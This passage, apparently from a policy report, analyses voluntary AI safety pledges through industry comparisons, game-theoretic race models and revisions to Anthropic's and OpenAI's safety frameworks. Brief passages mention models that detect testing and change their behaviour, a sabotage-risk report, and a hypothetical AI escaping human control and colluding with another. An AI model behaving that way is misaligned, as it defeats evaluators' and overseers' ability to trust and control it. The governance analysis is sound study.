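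The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care made accidents about 69% less likely. The companies, the association and the lack of penalties were the same in both studies, so the results probably differed because members had more to lose from accidents than from pollution. After Bhopal, an explosion at one chemical plant could bring new laws and angry neighbors to every plant. Routine pollution rarely made the news, and it cost money to reduce.

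### Nuclear inspections by INPO

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 killed nobody, but it frightened the public and threatened the whole American nuclear industry. Within a year, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), mainly through interviews and documents. The title refers to the fear that another accident at one plant could close them all.

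INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks every couple of years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where nobody wants to have the worst plant. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums.

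Embarrassment alone did not always make companies improve. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the chief executive soon left. INPO had more influence because a government regulator with the power to close reactors was also involved.

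Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, according to industry figures. This is weaker evidence than the chemical studies because every company with a reactor joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the whole decline can't be attributed to INPO. The inspections also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor.

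### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Many companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a certain percentage by a certain year. In *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020. About 61% met their targets and 9% reported missing them. The other 31% stopped reporting on their targets, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met them.

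The firms had chosen their own targets, and the pandemic lowered emissions in 2020 anyway, so the 61% may not reflect much extra effort. The researchers found press coverage of only three of the firms that missed their targets. Missing a target had no clear effect on a firm's share price, its environmental ratings or the tone of its coverage. Yet firms' coverage and ratings had improved when they announced the targets years earlier.

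### What AI companies have in common with them

The three industries differed in who checked the promises and what happened to companies that broke them.

| | Responsible Care, to 2001 | INPO | 2020 climate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None required | Regular inspections, partly by staff from other companies | Nobody responsible for checking outcomes |
| Penalties | Practically none | Embarrassment among peers, higher insurance costs, a regulator that could close plants | None that researchers could detect |
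| Precise wording | Codes described good management, without pollution limits | Detailed standards and a rating for every plant | A percentage and a year |
| Harm from another member's failure | High for accidents, low for routine pollution | Very high | Low |
| What happened | Fewer accidents, but slower progress on pollution | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns | Most met, but nearly a third dropped from view |

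Nuclear power had all four of the features that seem to help, so its record can't show which of them mattered most. The chemical industry is more informative because fear of another company's accident seems to have worked there even without inspectors or penalties, though only for failures that make headlines. The climate targets show that companies can easily abandon even a precise, easily checked promise if nobody checks it.

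Like the chemical industry of the 1990s, AI companies have an association of leading firms, mostly assess themselves, and make promises that range from preventing disasters to work the public never sees. If they follow the same pattern, they should put more effort into preventing disasters than into the less visible work. OpenAI's record fits this. It accepted the extra cost of monitoring its models soon after the Hugging Face attack, but it had kept Superalignment, which prepared for more distant dangers, short of computing power.

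King and Lenox could check chemical companies' claims against standard figures that the law required every plant to report, but researchers studying AI companies have no similar data on computing power spent on safety or attempts to steal model weights. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done about each promise, perhaps six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and its actions on each, although Anthropic decides what to include.

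Without such reports, AI pledges with a deadline could end up like the climate targets. OpenAI may never announce whether it met its Superalignment pledge, though reporters did look into it. Less famous companies know that their pledges get much less attention.

INPO is the most hopeful model, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat resemble its inspectors. INPO also shows that inspections can work even if the reports aren't public, as long as someone with influence reads them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability in which someone must be able to see what an organization does, make it justify itself and impose consequences if the answer isn't good enough. INPO could do all of this with a regulator's help. METR can see a good deal at Anthropic and can object in public, but it can't fine the company or stop a training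 run. Anthropic also invited METR in, whereas no American nuclear company could easily keep INPO out. The White House Accord's promise of outside assessment has no legal force.

Inspecting an AI model may also be harder than inspecting a reactor. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior. An evaluator could spend weeks testing such a model and learn little about how it would behave in ordinary use. Reading a company's records and talking to its staff would still help, which is one reason the dispute over access to employees matters.

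AI companies only partly share the fear that made INPO work. The Hugging Face attack brought lawsuits and hearings that could lead to rules for every developer, so companies have some reason to worry about each other's mistakes. But when one company's model misbehaves, its customers can switch to another company's within days, and a rival might gain more from their business than it loses in public trust. Most American nuclear companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly on electricity, so they had little to gain from each other's mistakes and could share what they knew about running a safe plant without losing customers.

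## Why competition can leave pledges without effect

If an AI company spends an extra month on safety, a rival may release a better model in the meantime. A nuclear company with a local monopoly doesn't face this risk. The argument that pledges have no effect starts from this difference. In its strongest form, it holds that two companies could both sincerely say they want a careful industry and still rush to keep up with each other.

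### A pledge in a two-company game

Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The table shows how good each outcome is for each company, counting its profits and its own share of any harm. The first number in each pair is Company A's and the second is Company B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

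Rushing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes, so A does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose both companies now publish a pledge to be careful. If breaking the pledge carries no penalty, the payoffs in the table don't change, and neither does each company's best choice. Even a company that fully believes its rival's pledge would get 4 by breaking its own and only 3 by keeping it.

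A penalty for breaking the pledge can change this by reducing the payoff for rushing by some amount k. Against a careful rival, a company now gets 4 − k from rushing and 3 from being careful. Against a rushing rival, it gets 1 − k from rushing and 0 from being careful. Being careful is therefore better in both cases if k is greater than 1. If k is only 0.5, both companies still rush and each gets 0.5 instead of 1, so the pledge lowers their payoffs without making anyone safer.

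The penalty for breaking a pledge also has to apply to both companies. Suppose A would lose 2 by breaking its pledge and B has promised nothing. A stays careful and gets 0, while B rushes and gets 4. Without the pledge, each would have got 1. This example illustrates Scott Alexander's worry about shaming AI companies. A company that expects this outcome has good reason to keep its pledge vague until its rival accepts the same penalty, which a law could impose on both.

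### When a believable statement is enough

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for rushing against a careful rival. Suppose that payoff is only 2.5, perhaps because customers switch back when the careful company's model arrives. A company that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful too, since 3 is more than 2.5. It still prefers to rush if it expects its rival to rush. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

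Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful is worth 3p on average, because it is worth 3 if the rival is careful and nothing otherwise. Rushing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 1.5p. Being careful is better when 3p is greater than 1 + 1.5p, or when p is above two thirds. A company that is 50% confident that its rival will be careful should therefore rush, and one that is 80% confident should be careful. A statement that raises a company's confidence from 50% to 80% changes its decision even without a penalty.

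Making the statement believable is hard. Even a company that plans to rush wants its rival to be careful, because it then gets a payoff of 2.5 instead of 1, so it would publish the same reassuring words as an honest company. Rivals need evidence that would be hard to fake, such as an outside evaluator's report on what the company is training.

An escape clause can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into the easier Stag Hunt. Suppose both companies promise to be careful unless the other rushes, with a penalty of 1.5 for breaking that promise. The penalty applies only to a company that rushes against a careful rival, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, while two companies that both rush still get 1 each. These payoffs match those in the Stag Hunt. The clause protects a careful company from being left with 0, which should make it more willing to accept a real penalty. But the clause also lets a company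 that wants to rush claim that its rival rushed first, and outsiders may be unable to check. Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it loosened its own policy in 2026.

### Five ways to change the game

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They stress that companies can do this while still competing, as long as they maintain an acceptable level of precaution. Each factor corresponds to a number in the games above.

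| Factor | Number it changes | Direction that helps |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p, the chance that the rival is careful | Up |
| Shared Upside | 3, when both are careful | Up |
| Low Exposure | 0, for being careful alone | Up |
| Low Advantage | 4 or 2.5, for rushing against a careful rival | Down |
| Shared Downside | 1, when both rush | Down |

Small changes in payoffs can matter a lot. In the Stag Hunt, if being careful alone has a payoff of 0.75 instead of 0, a company needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will be careful to justify being careful itself.

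OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so those that switched had little to fear from competitors that didn't. Makers of USB connectors gain nothing by ignoring the standard, because their plugs wouldn't fit. Neither example applies easily to AI pledges, because the solder rule was a law and a hastily tested model works with customers' software just as well as a carefully tested one.

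Fear of disaster is a less reliable reason for caution than the table suggests. If two rushing companies in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma would probably cause a catastrophe, each gets −1 instead of 1. A company would then rather be careful than join a rushing rival, but it would still rush if its rival were careful. Each wants the other to back down, as in the game of Chicken. A believable pledge to be careful can then backfire, because it gives the rival reason to think rushing is safe. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in games like this, more trust makes a company less inclined to cooperate.

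They also describe their analysis as pessimistic. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although companies that enter a market later can often copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. Their simple game is also played only once, whereas real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate against a rival that cheats. Repeated dealings should make cooperation easier, unless AI advances so fast that one breach decides the race.

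### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Real companies choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

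A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster, which matters only in the one case in n when the team wins. The gain and the cost balance when

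s = μ / (en)

as long as μ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. If μ and e are both 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the risk. In the same two-team race, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, or if each learns both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

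A pledge has no effect in this model unless it changes what a team wants. OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a careful rival would do that, because a company that would gladly help its rival finish has very low enmity. But OpenAI never defined what would trigger the promise. In the model, each team picks its safety level once and can't respond to the others, which leaves out much of what could make pledges work.

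### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which each team works safely or unsafely at every step. Safe work costs more and takes longer, but unsafe work may lead to a disaster that wipes out the team's gains. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

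- Below about 33%, the teams do better as a group by working unsafely, and they do so.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group by working safely, but unsafe strategies spread anyway.
- Above about 78%, safe strategies spread without any help.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of teams that can promise each other to work safely. If a team breaks its promise, the partner it cheated or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that never makes a promise faces no punishment.

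The most successful strategy in much of the middle range is to promise, keep the promise if the partner does too, and punish a partner that cheats. Teams with this strategy work unsafely against anyone who refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage over them. Promises work well when punishing a cheat reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 units and the cheat's by 1 unit. When punishment slows both by 1 unit, some teams that promise and cheat survive.

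This supports voluntary commitments only when they bind the teams that choose to join and someone can quickly catch and slow a team that cheats. AI companies have no comparable way to slow a rival that breaks a safety pledge. They can criticize it or recruit its staff, but doing so may hurt them more than the rival.

Han and colleagues also presented their approach as a way to avoid over-regulation, because it leaves teams free to take risks when the danger is low. But "low" can mean a 30% chance of disaster, because a disaster in their model harms only the team that caused it. If it also killed bystanders, far fewer risks would be worth taking.

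### Seeing a rival slow down

Two recent models more closely match the slowdown Amodei proposed in September 2026, but they differ on whether companies could sustain one voluntarily. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) imagine two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at full speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

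Fudenberg and Koh summarize how dangerous racing is in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slowdown, because either one would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms can settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research, much as in the Stag Hunt. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both firms to race.

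No government enforces the slowdown. A firm holds back because its rival would notice a breach and start racing too. The slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can develop models in secret, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing progress sooner. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the danger, but the teams in their model use it only once, to set their own safety level, and can't retaliate if a rival cuts its precautions. Evaluators are therefore most useful if rivals receive the findings in time to react, which METR's current terms at Anthropic don't guarantee.

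The firms also need to start close enough to the safe level. If safety research is already far behind, the leader may prefer to keep racing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each devote a fixed share of their computing power to improving AI capabilities. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main scenario, the companies choose a share of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The best common rule for the companies would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. But a voluntary pledge to follow that rule would fail, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

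If one company follows the rule alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but the rivals' response contradicts the claim that competitors always make up for a company that slows down. Gan finds that this response depends on the size of the prize for winning. With a smaller prize, rivals could speed up when another company begins to slow down.

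Pledges to do more safety work, by contrast, can make the race less dangerous without slowing it. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, they all race faster, but the risk still falls from 75% to about 54%.

Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at 50%, so none of these figures are forecasts. Because the model assumes that companies race that hard, it can't show that real ones do. It also excludes the retaliation that sustains a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The disagreement is mostly about whether companies could detect a breach and respond before the cheat gained a lasting lead.

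### Investors and computing suppliers

A frontier developer depends on others for enormous amounts of money and computing power, and some critics of self-regulation argue that this dependence rules out costly restraint. Investors and suppliers spend billions because they expect a return, so a company that might refuse to release a profitable model for the public's sake is a worse investment than a competitor that would release it. If the company does hold back, its backers can move their money and chips to other developers, and researchers will follow.

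On this view, the companies at the frontier are those that haven't let a pledge reduce their profits. Some may have sincere leaders and elaborate safeguards, but they would have to abandon financially costly promises or be replaced by a competitor that made none. The critics point to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, when Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, was ready to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow.

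This pressure would make pledges harder to keep in both games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if investor pressure lowers a careful company's payoff by 0.5, the penalty for breaking a pledge has to exceed 1.5 instead of 1. In the Stag Hunt, the same loss means that being careful is never the better choice, however much a company trusts its rival. But investors might object only when a rival pulls ahead, in which case the confidence a company needs that its rival will be careful rises only from about 67% to 75%.

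The argument is probably too sweeping. Safety work can make a product more reliable, and investors would lose heavily if a company's model caused a disaster. Investors also bought Anthropic's shares despite its warning that safety measures could slow it down. A delay of several weeks doesn't show whether they accepted a slowdown or assumed that Anthropic would never let it become large.

Backers may also care more about time than about money. A developer can give a safety team some of its chips and still launch on schedule, whereas a long delay affects everything after it. This would help explain why Anthropic could deploy the ASL-3 classifiers but saw no practical way to meet a security standard that might have required a pause of years. It explains Superalignment less well, since OpenAI denied that team computing power rather than time.

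### Which game the industry is in

Some companies may not face a dilemma, because they would rather all race than all work safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two teams that always work safely earn 59 each, while two that never do earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong. The unsafe teams earn more on average unless the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Below that level, a pledge to work safely can't help the teams reach an outcome they both prefer.

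Executives who disagree about the danger may therefore see different payoffs from racing and slowing down. In the scenario Gan borrowed, the risk is 75%, while the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but a company that believes the higher one has far more reason to want a joint slowdown. Zuckerberg's refusal to join one could mean that he expects rivals to cheat, or that he sees little to gain even if they don't.

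Whether competition resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on the pledge. Companies have good commercial reasons to test their models before release, whatever their rivals do. A pledge to limit the speed of progress comes much closer to the dilemma, because a company that slows down can lose its lead to its rivals. Breaking a pledge also seems to do a company little harm. OpenAI lost prominent researchers and received bad publicity over Superalignment, but it remained one of the leading developers.

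Amodei's proposal looks more like a move in a Stag Hunt, because he asked rivals to slow down together with Anthropic. But a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could make the same request, since it would also want its rivals to slow down. For now, the Prisoner's Dilemma seems the safer assumption for pledges about pace, because the companies that praised the proposal haven't agreed on a limit, though they may just need more time to negotiate one.

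The best test of whether companies are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma would be what one does after learning that its rivals really have slowed down. It would stay careful in a Stag Hunt and try to get ahead in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Outsiders would need reliable information about training schedules to tell the difference. Internal documents could also show whether executives chose a schedule because they feared a rival or because they thought the risk was small.

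Sales figures could show how much a lead is worth. If customers who leave for a better model soon return when their old provider catches up, companies lose less by waiting than they fear. If those customers stay with the new provider for years, even a short delay could be very expensive.

Anthropic's stock market listing offers a way to test the argument about investors. The company's current delay is a poor test because investors could read about it before they bought shares. A longer, unexpected delay would show more clearly what they will tolerate.

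## How companies loosen their goals when rivals do not follow

AI companies write their own safety policies, so a company that finds a safety goal too burdensome can usually change it instead of breaking it. It can redefine a danger threshold so that its next model falls below it, or rely on an escape clause. It can argue that its model adds little danger because a rival already sells one that is just as risky. It can also turn a promise into a target that it only hopes to reach, or delete the promise without announcing the change.

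Any of these changes can also be an honest correction, because companies wrote the first frontier safety frameworks before anyone had tried to follow one. Timing can help outsiders tell a correction from a loosened commitment, since a change looks worse when the old wording was about to put the company at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic first revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, thirteen months after publishing it. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. The revision required only further tests and faster work on preparing the safeguards, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic had decided that these abilities did not justify ASL-3. The revision also lengthened the interval between rounds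 of testing from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that it had just finished a round three days late, and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests.

Anthropic dropped another promise more quietly in March 2025. It had said it would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In its public summary of the revision, Anthropic mentioned a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but it disclosed the dropped promise only in the changelog at the back of the policy.

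In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before announcing that it had put the standard into effect. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a jailbreak would give many more people access to a dangerous one. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

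Anthropic also widened the conditions under which it could loosen its restrictions. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and urge the US government to act.

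### What changed in version 3.0

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A reader would expect Anthropic to pause if those measures weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is a looser test, because a company that expects enormous benefits can accept a great deal of risk.

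The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse, and advice for policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go much further, with developers making a strong argument that their models won't make such an attack significantly more likely, even if a capable group tries to steal the weights. This would probably require protection against government-backed hackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic had implied that it would meet such a standard even if its rivals did not.

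| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | Promised only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Starting point | A high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less | A lower standard that Anthropic will raise if rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead |
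| Security against government-backed theft | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | New measures once AI could double the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk and a roadmap of safety goals |

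The two promises to delay apply only to models capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one rival has poor safeguards, even though that is the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI research at an awkward time. On 10 February 2026, it said Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one. Between the two announcements, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which was part of what crossing the old threshold would have required.

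Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy without saying why. They suggest the company may no longer have expected these dangers to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never had a formal threshold, so removing them was a smaller change than it might seem.

### The reports and roadmap that Anthropic added

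Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant further risks. The report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also discuss those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve any report that relies heavily on this argument.

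Publishing a report like this could embarrass Anthropic, since it would have to admit that the industry was creating a serious risk and that the company was going ahead anyway. But Anthropic writes the report itself, and it has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model reaches the highest research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. One demanding goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with outside searches run between April and September. Another goal was only to "launch" ambitious security projects. Anthropic had done so by April and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Dates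 and published results make it harder to abandon a goal unnoticed, but Anthropic can still revise the roadmap, and missing a target doesn't require it to delay a model.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would help it persuade rivals and governments to act. However, its test results were too ambiguous for that. A company can take precautions because it can't rule out a danger, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for asking a competitor to do the same.

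Its second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth, and safety discussions had made little progress in Washington. The third was that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research organization, which had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

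The argument about security is slightly weaker than it looks. RAND's remark was about Security Level 5, but Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mostly refer to Level 4. Anthropic might have reached Level 4 by accepting a long delay, which is the kind of sacrifice the old policy seemed to promise.

Critics also argued that Anthropic is partly responsible for the political climate. One said developers should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable instead of treating political will as beyond their control. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic really saw this as a problem no company could solve alone, it should push harder for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would limit the speed of AI progress, but he still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

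### Was it ever a commitment?

Karnofsky expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledged that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He wished the original policy had given that impression less. But he had wanted policies that would get safety work done inside companies and give legislators something to build on, and he said a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He had always expected the first version to change a great deal.

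Karnofsky also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire, because in the current political climate it would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for rivals to recruit staff and raise money. He is not a neutral judge, since he led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Anthropic's president.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, remembered the policy differently. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. When he questioned them about what he took to be an earlier promise not to advance the frontier of AI, they denied making it, but almost always said the safety policy was a real commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Habryka argued that if the policy had always depended on rivals doing the same, Anthropic could have said so directly.

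Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the policy in 2023 by saying it made clear when the company would pause. He replied that this had been true of the text at the time, and that he had never claimed it would stay the same. Habryka thought this missed the point and wrote, "That's not how commitments work." He argued that if Anthropic could change the policy whenever its leaders decided a pause was a bad idea, their opinion was the condition that really mattered.

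Other critics said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the old promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few could say who had promised them what. He also disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because version 3.0 had taken a year from when he started pushing for it in February 2025.

The written record partly supports each side. From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones, and Habryka accepted that Karnofsky's public statements had been consistent. But Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and the unconditional promise at the start of the document, so it can't fairly blame critics for overlooking the footnote after telling them to hold it to the promise.

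Karnofsky is right that changing the policy took effort, but nearly all of the obstacles were inside Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, but it can wait until the day the change takes effect. A promise to give six months' notice before weakening the policy would have left Anthropic free to learn from experience while giving employees and governments time to object.

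Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and be tempted to play down the added risk, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, but thought it could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

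### Judging a model by its rivals

OpenAI adopted a similar exception ten months before version 3.0. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, did not let it relax its safeguards because of a rival. The April 2025 version does if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

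These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's escape clause. OpenAI reasons that if terrorists can already use a rival's unprotected model, stronger filters on its own model will mostly inconvenience legitimate users. Williams and colleagues call the extra danger from a particular model its marginal risk. They found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 assessed this risk relative to rivals' models, explicitly or by implication. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September but could still reduce security for a model no more capable than others with weaker protection.

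Williams and colleagues think companies will struggle to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately. Anthropic could not tell whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's model. A company may overestimate a rival's capabilities because it relies on the rival's marketing, or underestimate its safeguards because the rival keeps them secret, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

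Even if a company is right that the rival's model is more dangerous, that may not justify weaker safeguards. An attacker might not know that the rival's model is more dangerous, or might find it harder to use. An attacker could also do more with two models that have different strengths than with either one alone. Other harms increase with every additional careless company. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, assuming the risks are independent. If both escape, they might help each other.

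Standards could fall across the industry if companies only had to stay above their weakest rival. Suppose one company's filters block 99% of dangerous requests, another's block 95% and a third's block 80%. The first two could both drop to 81%, and the first would then let through 19 dangerous requests in every hundred instead of one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

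Standards could also fall gradually if each company adds an amount of risk that seems negligible and nobody is responsible for the total. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn that a company might increase its legal liability by weakening a safeguard it had introduced, because it could no longer claim it hadn't foreseen the danger.

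### Revisions since February 2026

Williams and Freund feared that rivals would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. It is unclear whether any did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also backed away from promises to pause, but this doesn't establish that they were following Anthropic. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both added their provisions about rivals before version 3.0, in the months after Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024. They may have copied Anthropic or taken the idea from METR, which had recommended escape clauses since 2023.

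OpenAI justified releasing Astra, its first Critical model, by citing the strength of its own safeguards, which is a harder case to make than pointing to a careless rival.

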